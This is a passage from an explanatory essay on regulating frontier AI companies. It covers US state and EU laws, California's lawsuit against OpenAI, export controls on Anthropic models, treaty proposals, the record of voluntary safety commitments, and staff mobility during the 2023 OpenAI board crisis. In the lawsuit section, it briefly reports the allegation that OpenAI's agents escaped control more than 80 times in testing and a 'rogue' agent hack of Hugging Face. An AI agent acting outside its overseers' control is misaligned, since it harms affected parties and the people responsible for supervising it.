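New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. Illinois has passed a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency of this kind is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

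The EU AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever their own policies promise. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, and it can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which is formally voluntary. The Institute for Law & AI explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Commission plans to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code, and offers them "increased trust" in return. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but the Act still applies to it. A company therefore gains much less by rejecting the code than by rejecting an ordinary voluntary commitment.

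### Lawsuits over misleading promises

The biggest enforcement action over an AI company's safety practices so far relies on much older law. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta calls the company's safety and security promises deceptive and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified.

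Bonta also wants civil penalties under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices, as Lecher (2026) explains in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*. At $2,500 each, 80 violations would cost OpenAI only $200,000. But courts can count each misled customer as a separate violation, so a million misled customers would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion. The court hasn't yet ruled on these claims.

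Other states acted first, mostly over harm to people who use ChatGPT. In June, the Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land (2026) reported. The Federal Trade Commission could bring a similar case. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and impose heavy penalties if the company breaks it. Promises that began as voluntary can therefore become very expensive to break. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion to settle a charge that it had broken an order about its privacy promises.

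A listed company also answers to its investors. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in November 2026. People who bought shares in the offering can sue over a material false statement in the offering documents without proving that Anthropic meant to deceive them. If the shares fell to $60 because the truth came out, buyers could claim up to $23 per share. Those who bought later have to prove intent or recklessness. Courts usually treat a phrase like "we take safety seriously" as too vague to be false, and a company that states a plan honestly and later drops it has rarely committed fraud. Falsely claiming that a particular safeguard was already in place would be much riskier.

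Securities law protects investors rather than the public. If Anthropic broke a safety promise and its shares rose, investors would have no loss to claim for. The SEC has penalized exaggerated claims about AI, but on a small scale. In 2024 it fined two investment firms a total of $400,000 for overstating their use of AI.

Laws against deception can also discourage companies from making promises, because a precise public commitment gives prosecutors and investors something to compare with the company's behaviour. The EU's approach avoids this problem because its main duties don't depend on what a company has promised.

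### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

The US government has also stopped a company directly. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a letter, issued under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, with an order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards.

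The letter relied on export controls, which lawyers had not expected the government to use in this way. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department, called the move "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that a foreigner who could ask a model for controlled information has only potential access to it, and the Commerce Department had said that potential access is not an export. A Biden-era rule would have listed model weights as a controlled item, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

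Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group the government had vetted. In early August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, considers the framework voluntary in name only.

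These events show that a government can impose in a day the restraint that years of voluntary commitments haven't achieved. They also show that compulsory restraint doesn't eliminate leakage, since a company bound by an order can still lose customers to competitors. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* argues that the restriction was hard to sustain because comparable models remained available elsewhere, and Stratfor's analysts worried that such limits would shift sales to Chinese developers.

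Companies also can't plan around a secret framework, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply it evenly. Anthropic had been in a public fight with the same government only months before the June letter. Even if safety was the only reason for the letter, officials could easily use a power this broad for other purposes.

### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Amodei now supports much of this view, though he also believes in the race to the top. In June 2026 he wrote that transparency laws were not enough and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of unsafe models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay lists five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises them:

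1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed testers would examine the models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
3. Every company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days, instead of Anthropic's voluntary 14, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
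5. Companies couldn't train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

The second and fifth principles would make the biggest change. SB 53 lets a company set its own safety limits, while these principles would let somebody else stop it from training a model. The law would still need a definition of capability that companies couldn't easily get around, and Anthropic has had to revise its own definition more than once.

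Anthropic would gain from some of this. Karpf notes that Amodei wants the government to require practices that Anthropic already has, which would cost its rivals more than it costs Anthropic. That is a reason for people outside Anthropic to write the details, but it is a weak argument against the principles, since any rule that makes careless companies catch up will favour the ones that were careful first. Barmann reports that a comprehensive AI bill before Congress hasn't passed, despite support from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

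### A treaty that limits computing power

American law cannot stop training in China, so in November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a treaty to be led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, far fewer than today's leading models need, and would put runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> under supervision. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a facility that inspectors could monitor. The treaty would also ban some kinds of research, because better methods would let developers do more with less computing power.

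The limit on unmonitored chips is low so that a small hidden cluster couldn't break the cap quickly. Sixteen H100s running at about 40 percent of their top speed would need roughly five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The main dangers would be large hidden clusters and research that makes the cap obsolete.

This proposal deals with outside options more thoroughly than any other in this debate, because a researcher who dislikes the limits could not legally train a large model in any country that joined. But the proposal would also stop far more than Amodei wants to, and it needs two rival governments to accept intrusive inspections while each hopes to win.

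### Whether companies would leave to escape the rules

A company that faces strict rules might move to a place with weaker ones. OpenAI, the best-known example, has reportedly considered this twice. In May 2023 Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI has since signed the EU's code of practice.

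In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California. The issue was the company's plan to become a more conventional for-profit, which the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could have blocked. OpenAI said it had no plans to move. Bonta let a modified plan go ahead the following month, and OpenAI stayed. A year later he sued the company in a San Francisco court.

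There is good reason to doubt threats to leave, although two cases from one company don't prove that nobody ever will. The EU's rules apply to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever its offices are. New York's apply to models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state. A company that moved its headquarters to Texas would therefore still have to follow these rules if it wanted customers in New York or Paris.

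Suppose a company makes a profit of €2 billion a year in Europe and would have to spend €100 million a year to comply with European rules. Leaving would save it €100 million a year but cost it €2 billion, so by the outside option principle, regulators can ignore a threat to leave. They should take the threat more seriously if the rules would delay every new model by a year, or if the market is small, because a country that buys very little AI has much less to bargain with than the EU does.

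Companies can also withdraw only some of their products from a market. In 2024 Meta withheld some new models from Europe, citing uncertainty about the rules, while it continued to run Facebook and Instagram there. A regulator that relies on market access has little power over a developer that sells nothing in its territory, or over a model that a company uses only in its own research elsewhere. Amodei thinks such internal use is now a main cause of faster progress, so this is a serious gap. SB 53's main duties cover only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so researchers who leave a large company to found their own could avoid those duties for years.

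Changing a law may cost a company less than relocating to escape it. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that discouraged state AI laws and told his advisers to work with Congress on a federal law to override them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). If Congress passed a weak override law, every company would escape the state rules without relocating. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic accepts that a federal law could override state rules on the specific safety matters it covers, but wants states to remain free to regulate everything else.

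### The case for self-regulation

Companies can act much faster than legislatures. Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait as soon as Amodei announced it, while Congress hasn't passed even the bill the leading companies support. Companies also know more about their models than officials do. *Trust but Verify* describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in bad rules if they act early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. Voluntary policies let companies try different safeguards and drop the ones that don't work. California, New York and the EU all drew on company frameworks when they wrote their rules, so self-regulation has already helped produce better law.

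Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the companies' autumn agreement with the White House "in many ways a positive step" towards an industry standard, though he thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. Supporters of self-regulation can point to June 2026, when the government used a doubtful legal power to shut down two models and reversed the decision within three weeks. SB 53 could also weaken stricter voluntary promises, like the safety certificate in the earlier example, if complying with the law is enough to reassure customers.

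Companies know which tests are informative and can update them every few months. These are good reasons to let companies choose their methods, but weaker reasons to let them decide whether they have passed. A company that has just spent billions of dollars on a model will find it hard to judge the results impartially, however expert it is. Lawmakers could leave the design of the tests largely to the companies and still give an independent body the power to stop a release.

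## How far AI companies have kept their promises

The need for someone to have the power to stop a release depends on how well companies behave without it. The three views disagree about whether concern for reputation is enough to make companies keep their promises. The record since 2023 helps show which view is right, although much of it comes from the companies themselves.

### The White House commitments of 2023

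In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. There were no penalties for breaking the promises, and nobody had the job of monitoring whether companies kept them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using their wording. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three questions, which asked whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence.

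Two members of the research team separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, and the whole team settled any differences. The two agreed on 76 percent, but two people tossing coins would agree on about half. Much of the disagreement came from vague promises, such as "protecting children".

The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for the eight promises were:

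| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find dangers (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

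The highest average score is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and got most of their points automatically. The other eight averaged 84 percent. The lowest average, for protecting model weights, is uncertain because Palantir gets zero in the paper's text but full marks in its score table. If the text is right, the average is 17 percent.

A bigger problem is that the researchers could score only public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything about what they were doing. A company with excellent security would score zero if it told nobody about it, and it might have good reason to keep quiet. Still, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each published enough to earn two of the three points for weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed something.

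The method can also be too generous. A company that described a safeguard it didn't use would still get the point. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A score of 53 percent therefore doesn't mean the average company kept 53 percent of its promises.

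### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The promises made in Seoul are easier to check, because each company had to publish a safety framework before the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The table combines METR's December 2025 list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, with the earlier count in METR (2025).

| Framework | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
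| First published between the summit and March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI (a draft) |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Twelve of the 20 signatories published a framework, and three already had one when they signed. xAI replaced its draft in August 2025, six months after the deadline. None of the other eight signatories published a framework between March and December, so missing the deadline doesn't seem to have put much pressure on them.

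The Midas Project (2025) used a stricter test and found that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fully kept the promise. Even basic facts can be disputed, such as whether a company has published a framework. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, recorded a published framework for Zhipu (now called Z.ai) in its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025). METR listed none the following month, and the institute has since changed its entry to "not published".

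In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they think may be natural in such a young field. More worryingly, they found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. In the earlier formula, a vague promise lowers *q*, the chance that others notice a breach, even if they can see everything the company does.

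In the most demanding Seoul promise, companies agreed to hold back any model whose risks they couldn't keep below their own thresholds. The promise made no exception if competitors were careless. The companies can argue that they still choose those thresholds, but the competitor clauses now in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies seem hard to reconcile with the spirit of the promise.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

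In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people who knew the team's work and said that it never received anything close to that amount and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker investigation that put the actual share at 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

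OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Both of the team's leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions about the 20 percent. Holmes writes in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research organisation. Altman and Brockman wrote that safety work needed rigorous testing and close links with the development of new models. That is a reason to reorganise the research, but it doesn't explain why the team didn't get the chips while it existed.

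The wording gives OpenAI some room to defend itself. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year or most of the total in the final year. The four years don't end until July 2027. The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units and OpenAI has ten times as much by 2027, the promised 20 units will be 2 percent of its total. OpenAI could then count other safety research towards the pledge and say it had kept its word, although few people who heard the promise in 2023 would have understood it that way.

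Outsiders learned about the shortfall only because insiders took the risk of talking about it. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about this term, and that OpenAI had never used it and was removing it.

The affair did some harm to OpenAI. Kahn counts at least six other safety researchers who had left in the preceding months, though their reasons varied. But investors valued the company at $157 billion that October, about twice its February valuation. Its value might have risen even more if it had kept the promise, but the damage to its reputation didn't stop it from raising money. This resembles the earlier case in which enough investors and customers don't care about a broken promise.

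### Safety reports that came late or not at all

The companies that signed the White House commitments also promised to publish a report on each significant new model the commitments covered. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a first, short safety report about three weeks later. It explained the delay by saying that the first release was experimental. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI, which never signed the White House commitments, released Grok 4 in July and published its report in August.

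OpenAI's explanation may be correct on a literal reading. The version of the commitments it signed covered only models more powerful than any already released, and OpenAI was already selling stronger models than GPT-4.1. Google's explanation is weaker, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models in the world and the public could already use it. A report published three weeks after release can still inform researchers, but it is too late to help anyone decide whether to release the model.

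### The ratings of 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, contains the latest broad ratings. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the previous edition, OpenAI and Anthropic both got a C+.

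The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause, which were among their most important promises. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". These four include the top-rated companies, and most of the lower-ranked ones had never pledged to pause.

These grades measure safety practices in general, and compliance with the Seoul commitments is only one of the 37 indicators. DeepSeek, for example, never signed the commitments, so it can't have broken them. The index describes Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as "substantially implemented", but this is based on what companies told the institute, which can't verify their claims. The institute also can't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they disclose so little. The evidence stops on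 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's November delay.

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their weights, even though their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about some of the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised in Seoul. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The grades may therefore be harsher than other experts would give, but readers can check the changes to the pause pledges in the companies' own documents.

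### Whether companies keep cheap promises and drop expensive ones

The White House study allows a rough test of this idea, because several commitments have an easy part and a harder one. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five reported the results of safety evaluations. All 16 had joined a forum for sharing information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Only those two had red-teamed for every danger on the list. The same pattern appears in OpenAI's compute pledge and in companies' retreat from their promises to pause, since pausing would hurt a company more than almost anything else it has promised.

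There are clear exceptions, however. Eight Seoul signatories didn't produce a full safety framework, even though writing one takes staff time but costs little compared with training a model. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, which is also inexpensive. In the other direction, Anthropic held back its Mythos models for about four months and later delayed a training run, although its written policy doesn't seem to have required it to delay the run.

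A better explanation is probably that companies keep the promises that also benefit them. Announcing what a new model can do is advertising, so every company does it. Publishing a safety framework helps a company that sells to cautious businesses or expects regulation, but may do little for a small developer that does neither. The recruiting example worked the same way.

The test has two weaknesses. First, some of the most expensive promises, such as securing model weights, are also the hardest to observe, so a study based on public evidence will tend to score them badly even if companies keep them. Second, a conditional promise appears to be kept until its condition is met. As far as outsiders know, nothing had forced Anthropic to pause under its 2023 pledge before it dropped the pledge in 2026, so a simple count would include neither a breach nor a costly promise kept.

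Companies have generally rewritten their pause pledges instead of openly breaking them. They wouldn't need to do this if they didn't care about their reputations, so they must expect an open breach to do at least some harm. But rewriting a pledge seems to do them fairly little harm, and reputation can't enforce a promise that the company has already removed. This supports Amodei's view for practices that are in a company's own interest and his critics' view for those that aren't.

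### What companies would have done without promising

None of these studies can show how much the promises changed what companies did. The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments averaged 69 percent, against 45 percent for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. Six of the eight companies with audio or image models help to run an industry group that sets standards for labelling content, so they might have labelled it even without the commitments.

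The timing of the Seoul frameworks is the best evidence that a promise mattered. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had no frameworks until the week or so before the deadline, when all four published one. At least some of them would probably have taken longer without the deadline.

Seven of the nine companies in the 2026 index signed in Seoul, and three of those already had frameworks. Of the other four, Meta and xAI published one, but Z.ai and Mistral didn't. Neither of the two companies that didn't sign, DeepSeek and Alibaba, has published one. This is consistent with signing having a modest effect, but six companies are far too few to be sure, and both non-signatories are Chinese, so different regulation could also explain the gap.

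Better records would show whether companies comply. For instance, OpenAI could have made its 20 percent pledge easy to check by publishing how many chip-hours the Superalignment team received each quarter. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report on every commitment six months after making it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that outsiders check whether a company follows its own framework, and notes that Anthropic and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, have committed to commission such reviews.

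To tell whether a promise changed anything, researchers would also need to know what the company was planning beforehand and what it did when keeping the promise became expensive. The most useful evidence would be internal documents from the time, such as a release schedule and the messages that led to a delay. Companies rarely publish these, but California's lawsuit against OpenAI may reveal some, because the state can demand internal records.

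## Whether staff can take the work elsewhere

A company that keeps an expensive promise can still lose the people it relies on, because they can usually resign. In November 2023 nearly everyone at OpenAI threatened to do so. The dispute was about who should run the company, not about a pause or a safety test, but it is the clearest example of what happens when staff with a good outside option disagree with a board that has the legal power to overrule them.

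### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board ran a nonprofit that controlled the business, and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman for failing to be "consistently candid" with it, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. Greg Brockman quit that evening, and three senior researchers also resigned.

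On Saturday the directors discussed taking Altman back, but they couldn't agree on terms. On Sunday he negotiated with them at OpenAI's offices, but they hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch, to run OpenAI instead. By Monday morning, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research unit at Microsoft. Nadella also told other OpenAI staff that they would be welcome there, Black Enterprise reported.

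A staff letter began to circulate the same day. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and that Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them. They would leave "imminently" unless the whole board resigned, appointed two new independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman, according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted that the Associated Press couldn't confirm that every signature was genuine. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, was among the signatories.

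The other three directors held out through Tuesday, but by Wednesday they had agreed to let Altman return under a new board. In exchange, one of them, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat, Altman and Brockman lost theirs, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. The investigation concluded in March 2024 that his behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he then rejoined the board.

### Why the threat worked

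Before Microsoft's offer, anyone who resigned would have had to find a job alone and leave their colleagues. Many employees also held OpenAI shares, and investors were about to buy some at a company valuation of $86 billion.

Suppose staying is worth 100 to a researcher if nearly everyone else stays, but only 20 if nearly everyone else goes, because her shares would then be worth little. Moving to Microsoft is worth 60. She stays if she expects the others to stay, and goes if she expects them to go. Microsoft's offer made a mass departure possible, but she still needed to know what the others would do, and she learned that from the letter.

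Nobody can be sure that the staff would have left. They wrote only that they "may choose" to, and most of them clearly preferred to have Altman back at OpenAI. By the outside option principle, though, Microsoft only had to be better than working for the existing board, even if it wasn't their first choice.

The researchers could also have taken their knowledge of which methods worked. Microsoft already owned the data centres where OpenAI trained its models, and it had a licence to use OpenAI's technology, except for any system that OpenAI's board judged to be AGI. So the staff could probably have resumed their work within months, but they couldn't have taken their OpenAI shares, the ChatGPT brand or its customers.

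According to the letter, the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A board that can accept losing its company is hard to threaten. Suppose the directors valued giving way at 40, and closing OpenAI at 60 if that would stop its work. They would then have held out. But if the staff carried on the work at Microsoft, leakage would be close to 100 percent, and no nonprofit board would oversee the work. Closing OpenAI might then be worth only 10 to the directors, so they would do better to give way.

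The directors also looked for alternatives. Two technology executives reportedly turned down the job of running OpenAI, and Amodei refused to discuss a merger with Anthropic. By Monday the board had appointed a new chief executive, but almost no staff were willing to work for him.

### Whether the board lost because it didn't explain itself

Another explanation for the directors' defeat is that they never told staff what Altman had done. Staff complained in their letter that the directors had "never provided any written evidence", as *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reports. Helen Toner, one of the directors, gave a fuller account only in May 2024, when she said that Altman had withheld information from the board and misinformed it about OpenAI's safety processes. In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that Sutskever and others had compiled about 70 pages of evidence for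 the board.

If staff had read those pages on the Friday, some might have supported the board, or at least waited. Staff may also have been less loyal to Altman than the number of signatures suggests, since Toner said many employees feared retaliation if they didn't back him. But Sutskever signed even though he had helped compile the evidence. He wrote on the Monday that he would do everything he could "to reunite the company". The likely collapse of OpenAI seems to have mattered more to him than the case against Altman.

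The two explanations are compatible, because the board's silence gave staff a reason to leave and Microsoft gave them somewhere to go. A board that wanted to impose a long pause could publish its reasons on the first day. It would find it harder to deal with staff having somewhere else to work, because its main supplier of computing power might also be glad to hire them.

### How often researchers move

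SignalFire, a venture capital firm that studies careers, estimated in 2025 that 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years. The figure was 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. If recruits left at a steady rate, OpenAI lost about 18 percent of them a year and Anthropic about 11 percent.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. This fits Amodei's argument that careful companies attract recruits. However, Anthropic was also growing quickly and its shares were rising, so the ratio can't show how many engineers moved because of safety.

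Pay can outweigh such preferences. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta replied that only a few senior people had received offers of that size. That summer it hired several OpenAI researchers, including Shengjia Zhao, who became its chief scientist.

Companies also hire whole teams. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license the technology of Windsurf, a coding start-up, and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. In both deals the hiring company ended up with the staff and a right to use what they had built, as Microsoft would have if OpenAI's staff had accepted its offer.

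Inflection signed the Seoul commitments two months after most of its staff left for Microsoft, so its promise covered a company that no longer had the team that built its models. Microsoft also signed in Seoul, so the staff who moved still worked under a similar promise. If a less careful company had hired them, Inflection's promise wouldn't have applied to their work there.

Staff who leave can also return quickly. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded a rival, Thinking Machines Lab, and two of its other founders went back to OpenAI in January 2026. A researcher who leaves a company because of a pause may also return when the pause ends, and counting resignations would then overstate the company's loss.

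### What keeps people where they are

AI companies give staff much of their pay in shares that vest, meaning that employees receive them gradually, often over four years. An employee with a $4 million grant who leaves after eighteen months gives up $2.5 million, or $7.5 million if the share price has tripled. But a rival that wants her badly enough can pay her that amount, so unvested shares make hiring her more expensive but don't prevent it.

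Visas mostly make it harder to leave without another job. Someone on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, usually has 60 days after a job ends to find another employer that will sponsor them. A large AI company can easily sponsor a visa, but a group founding its own company will find it harder, so visas probably push people towards established rivals.

Companies can't simply agree not to hire each other's staff. In 2010, the US Justice Department took action against Apple, Google and four other technology companies over agreements not to approach each other's employees. Such an agreement would remove one of the best ways for staff to escape a joint pause, but a pause backed by it would face the same legal risk.

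A non-compete agreement bars an employee from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where most American frontier companies are based, has treated these agreements as void since the nineteenth century. British courts enforce them if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some British staff to non-competes of up to a year while still paying them.

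The best evidence on how much non-competes matter comes from Michigan, which had banned them since 1905. In March 1985 the state repealed several old antitrust laws and, apparently by accident, the ban along with them. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who had worked in Michigan or in ten states that never enforced non-competes. They counted a change of job when an inventor's successive patents belonged to different companies. They then compared the trend in job changes after 1985 in Michigan with the trend in the other states.

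Marx and Fleming's *Non-compete Agreements* reports that once companies in Michigan could enforce non-competes, inventors' job mobility there fell by 8.1 percent relative to that of inventors in other states. The 2008 draft estimated a fall of 19.8 percent for inventors outside the car industry, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the method. If OpenAI loses 18 percent of its recruits a year, falls of these sizes would reduce that to 16.5 or 14.4 percent. The effect could be larger for AI researchers, because Michigan's most specialised inventors became twice as likely to stay with their employers, according to Marx and Fleming.

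Non-compete agreements can work without lawsuits. Marx interviewed 52 people in the speech recognition industry and found that a quarter of those who signed a non-compete and then changed jobs left the industry. None of those who left had been to court, but they expected trouble and left to avoid it.

However, some people blocked by non-competes move further away. In *Regional disadvantage?*, Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) followed 540,780 inventors and found that those in Michigan became 1.35 times as likely to leave the state after it began enforcing non-competes. In states that still didn't enforce them, inventors became 0.68 times as likely to leave. Those who left Michigan went mainly to places where non-competes were void, and the effect was strongest among inventors with the most influential work. A British researcher who wants to escape a non-compete may similarly consider moving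 to California.

Modest obstacles to changing jobs may be enough to keep staff from leaving during a short pause. A researcher who resigns over a six-week delay and has to wait six months before starting elsewhere would have been better off staying. Even in California, finding a new job and joining a new project can take most of six weeks. If the pause lasts two years, she would lose only a small part of it to the same obstacles.

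Non-competes have other drawbacks. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, found that making them easier to enforce leads to fewer patents, even though companies invest more in research. Somebody who wants AI to develop more slowly might not mind fewer patents. But non-competes also stop a careful researcher from leaving a careless company for a better one, which would weaken the competition for recruits that Amodei relies on.

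### When the US government limited stem-cell research

In August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private or state money, and California voters approved $3 billion for the field in 2004. This resembles a partial pause, in which one source of support disappears while others remain.

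Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, surveyed 1,033 American stem-cell scientists in autumn 2005 and got 365 usable replies. For comparison, he surveyed 3,751 researchers in less controversial areas of biomedicine and got 1,029. Among laboratory heads, 34 percent of the stem-cell scientists thought they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21 percent of the others.

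Stem-cell scientists were also more likely to have job offers. Levine reported offers from the previous year in an earlier article on the same surveys, which California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes at length. Heads of stem-cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as other respondents to have had any offer and 5.3 times as likely to have had one from abroad. About 12 percent had offers both at home and abroad, 7.5 times the rate among other respondents, which implies that about 1.6 percent of the other respondents had both.

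These large ratios rest on few cases. BioEdge's *ARE STEM CELL SCIENTISTS MIGRATING?* reports Levine's warning that there were "too few international offers" for firm conclusions. Many people turn offers down, and scientists in a growing field might get more offers regardless of the law. The low response rates could also exaggerate the effect if people who were thinking of leaving were more likely to answer.

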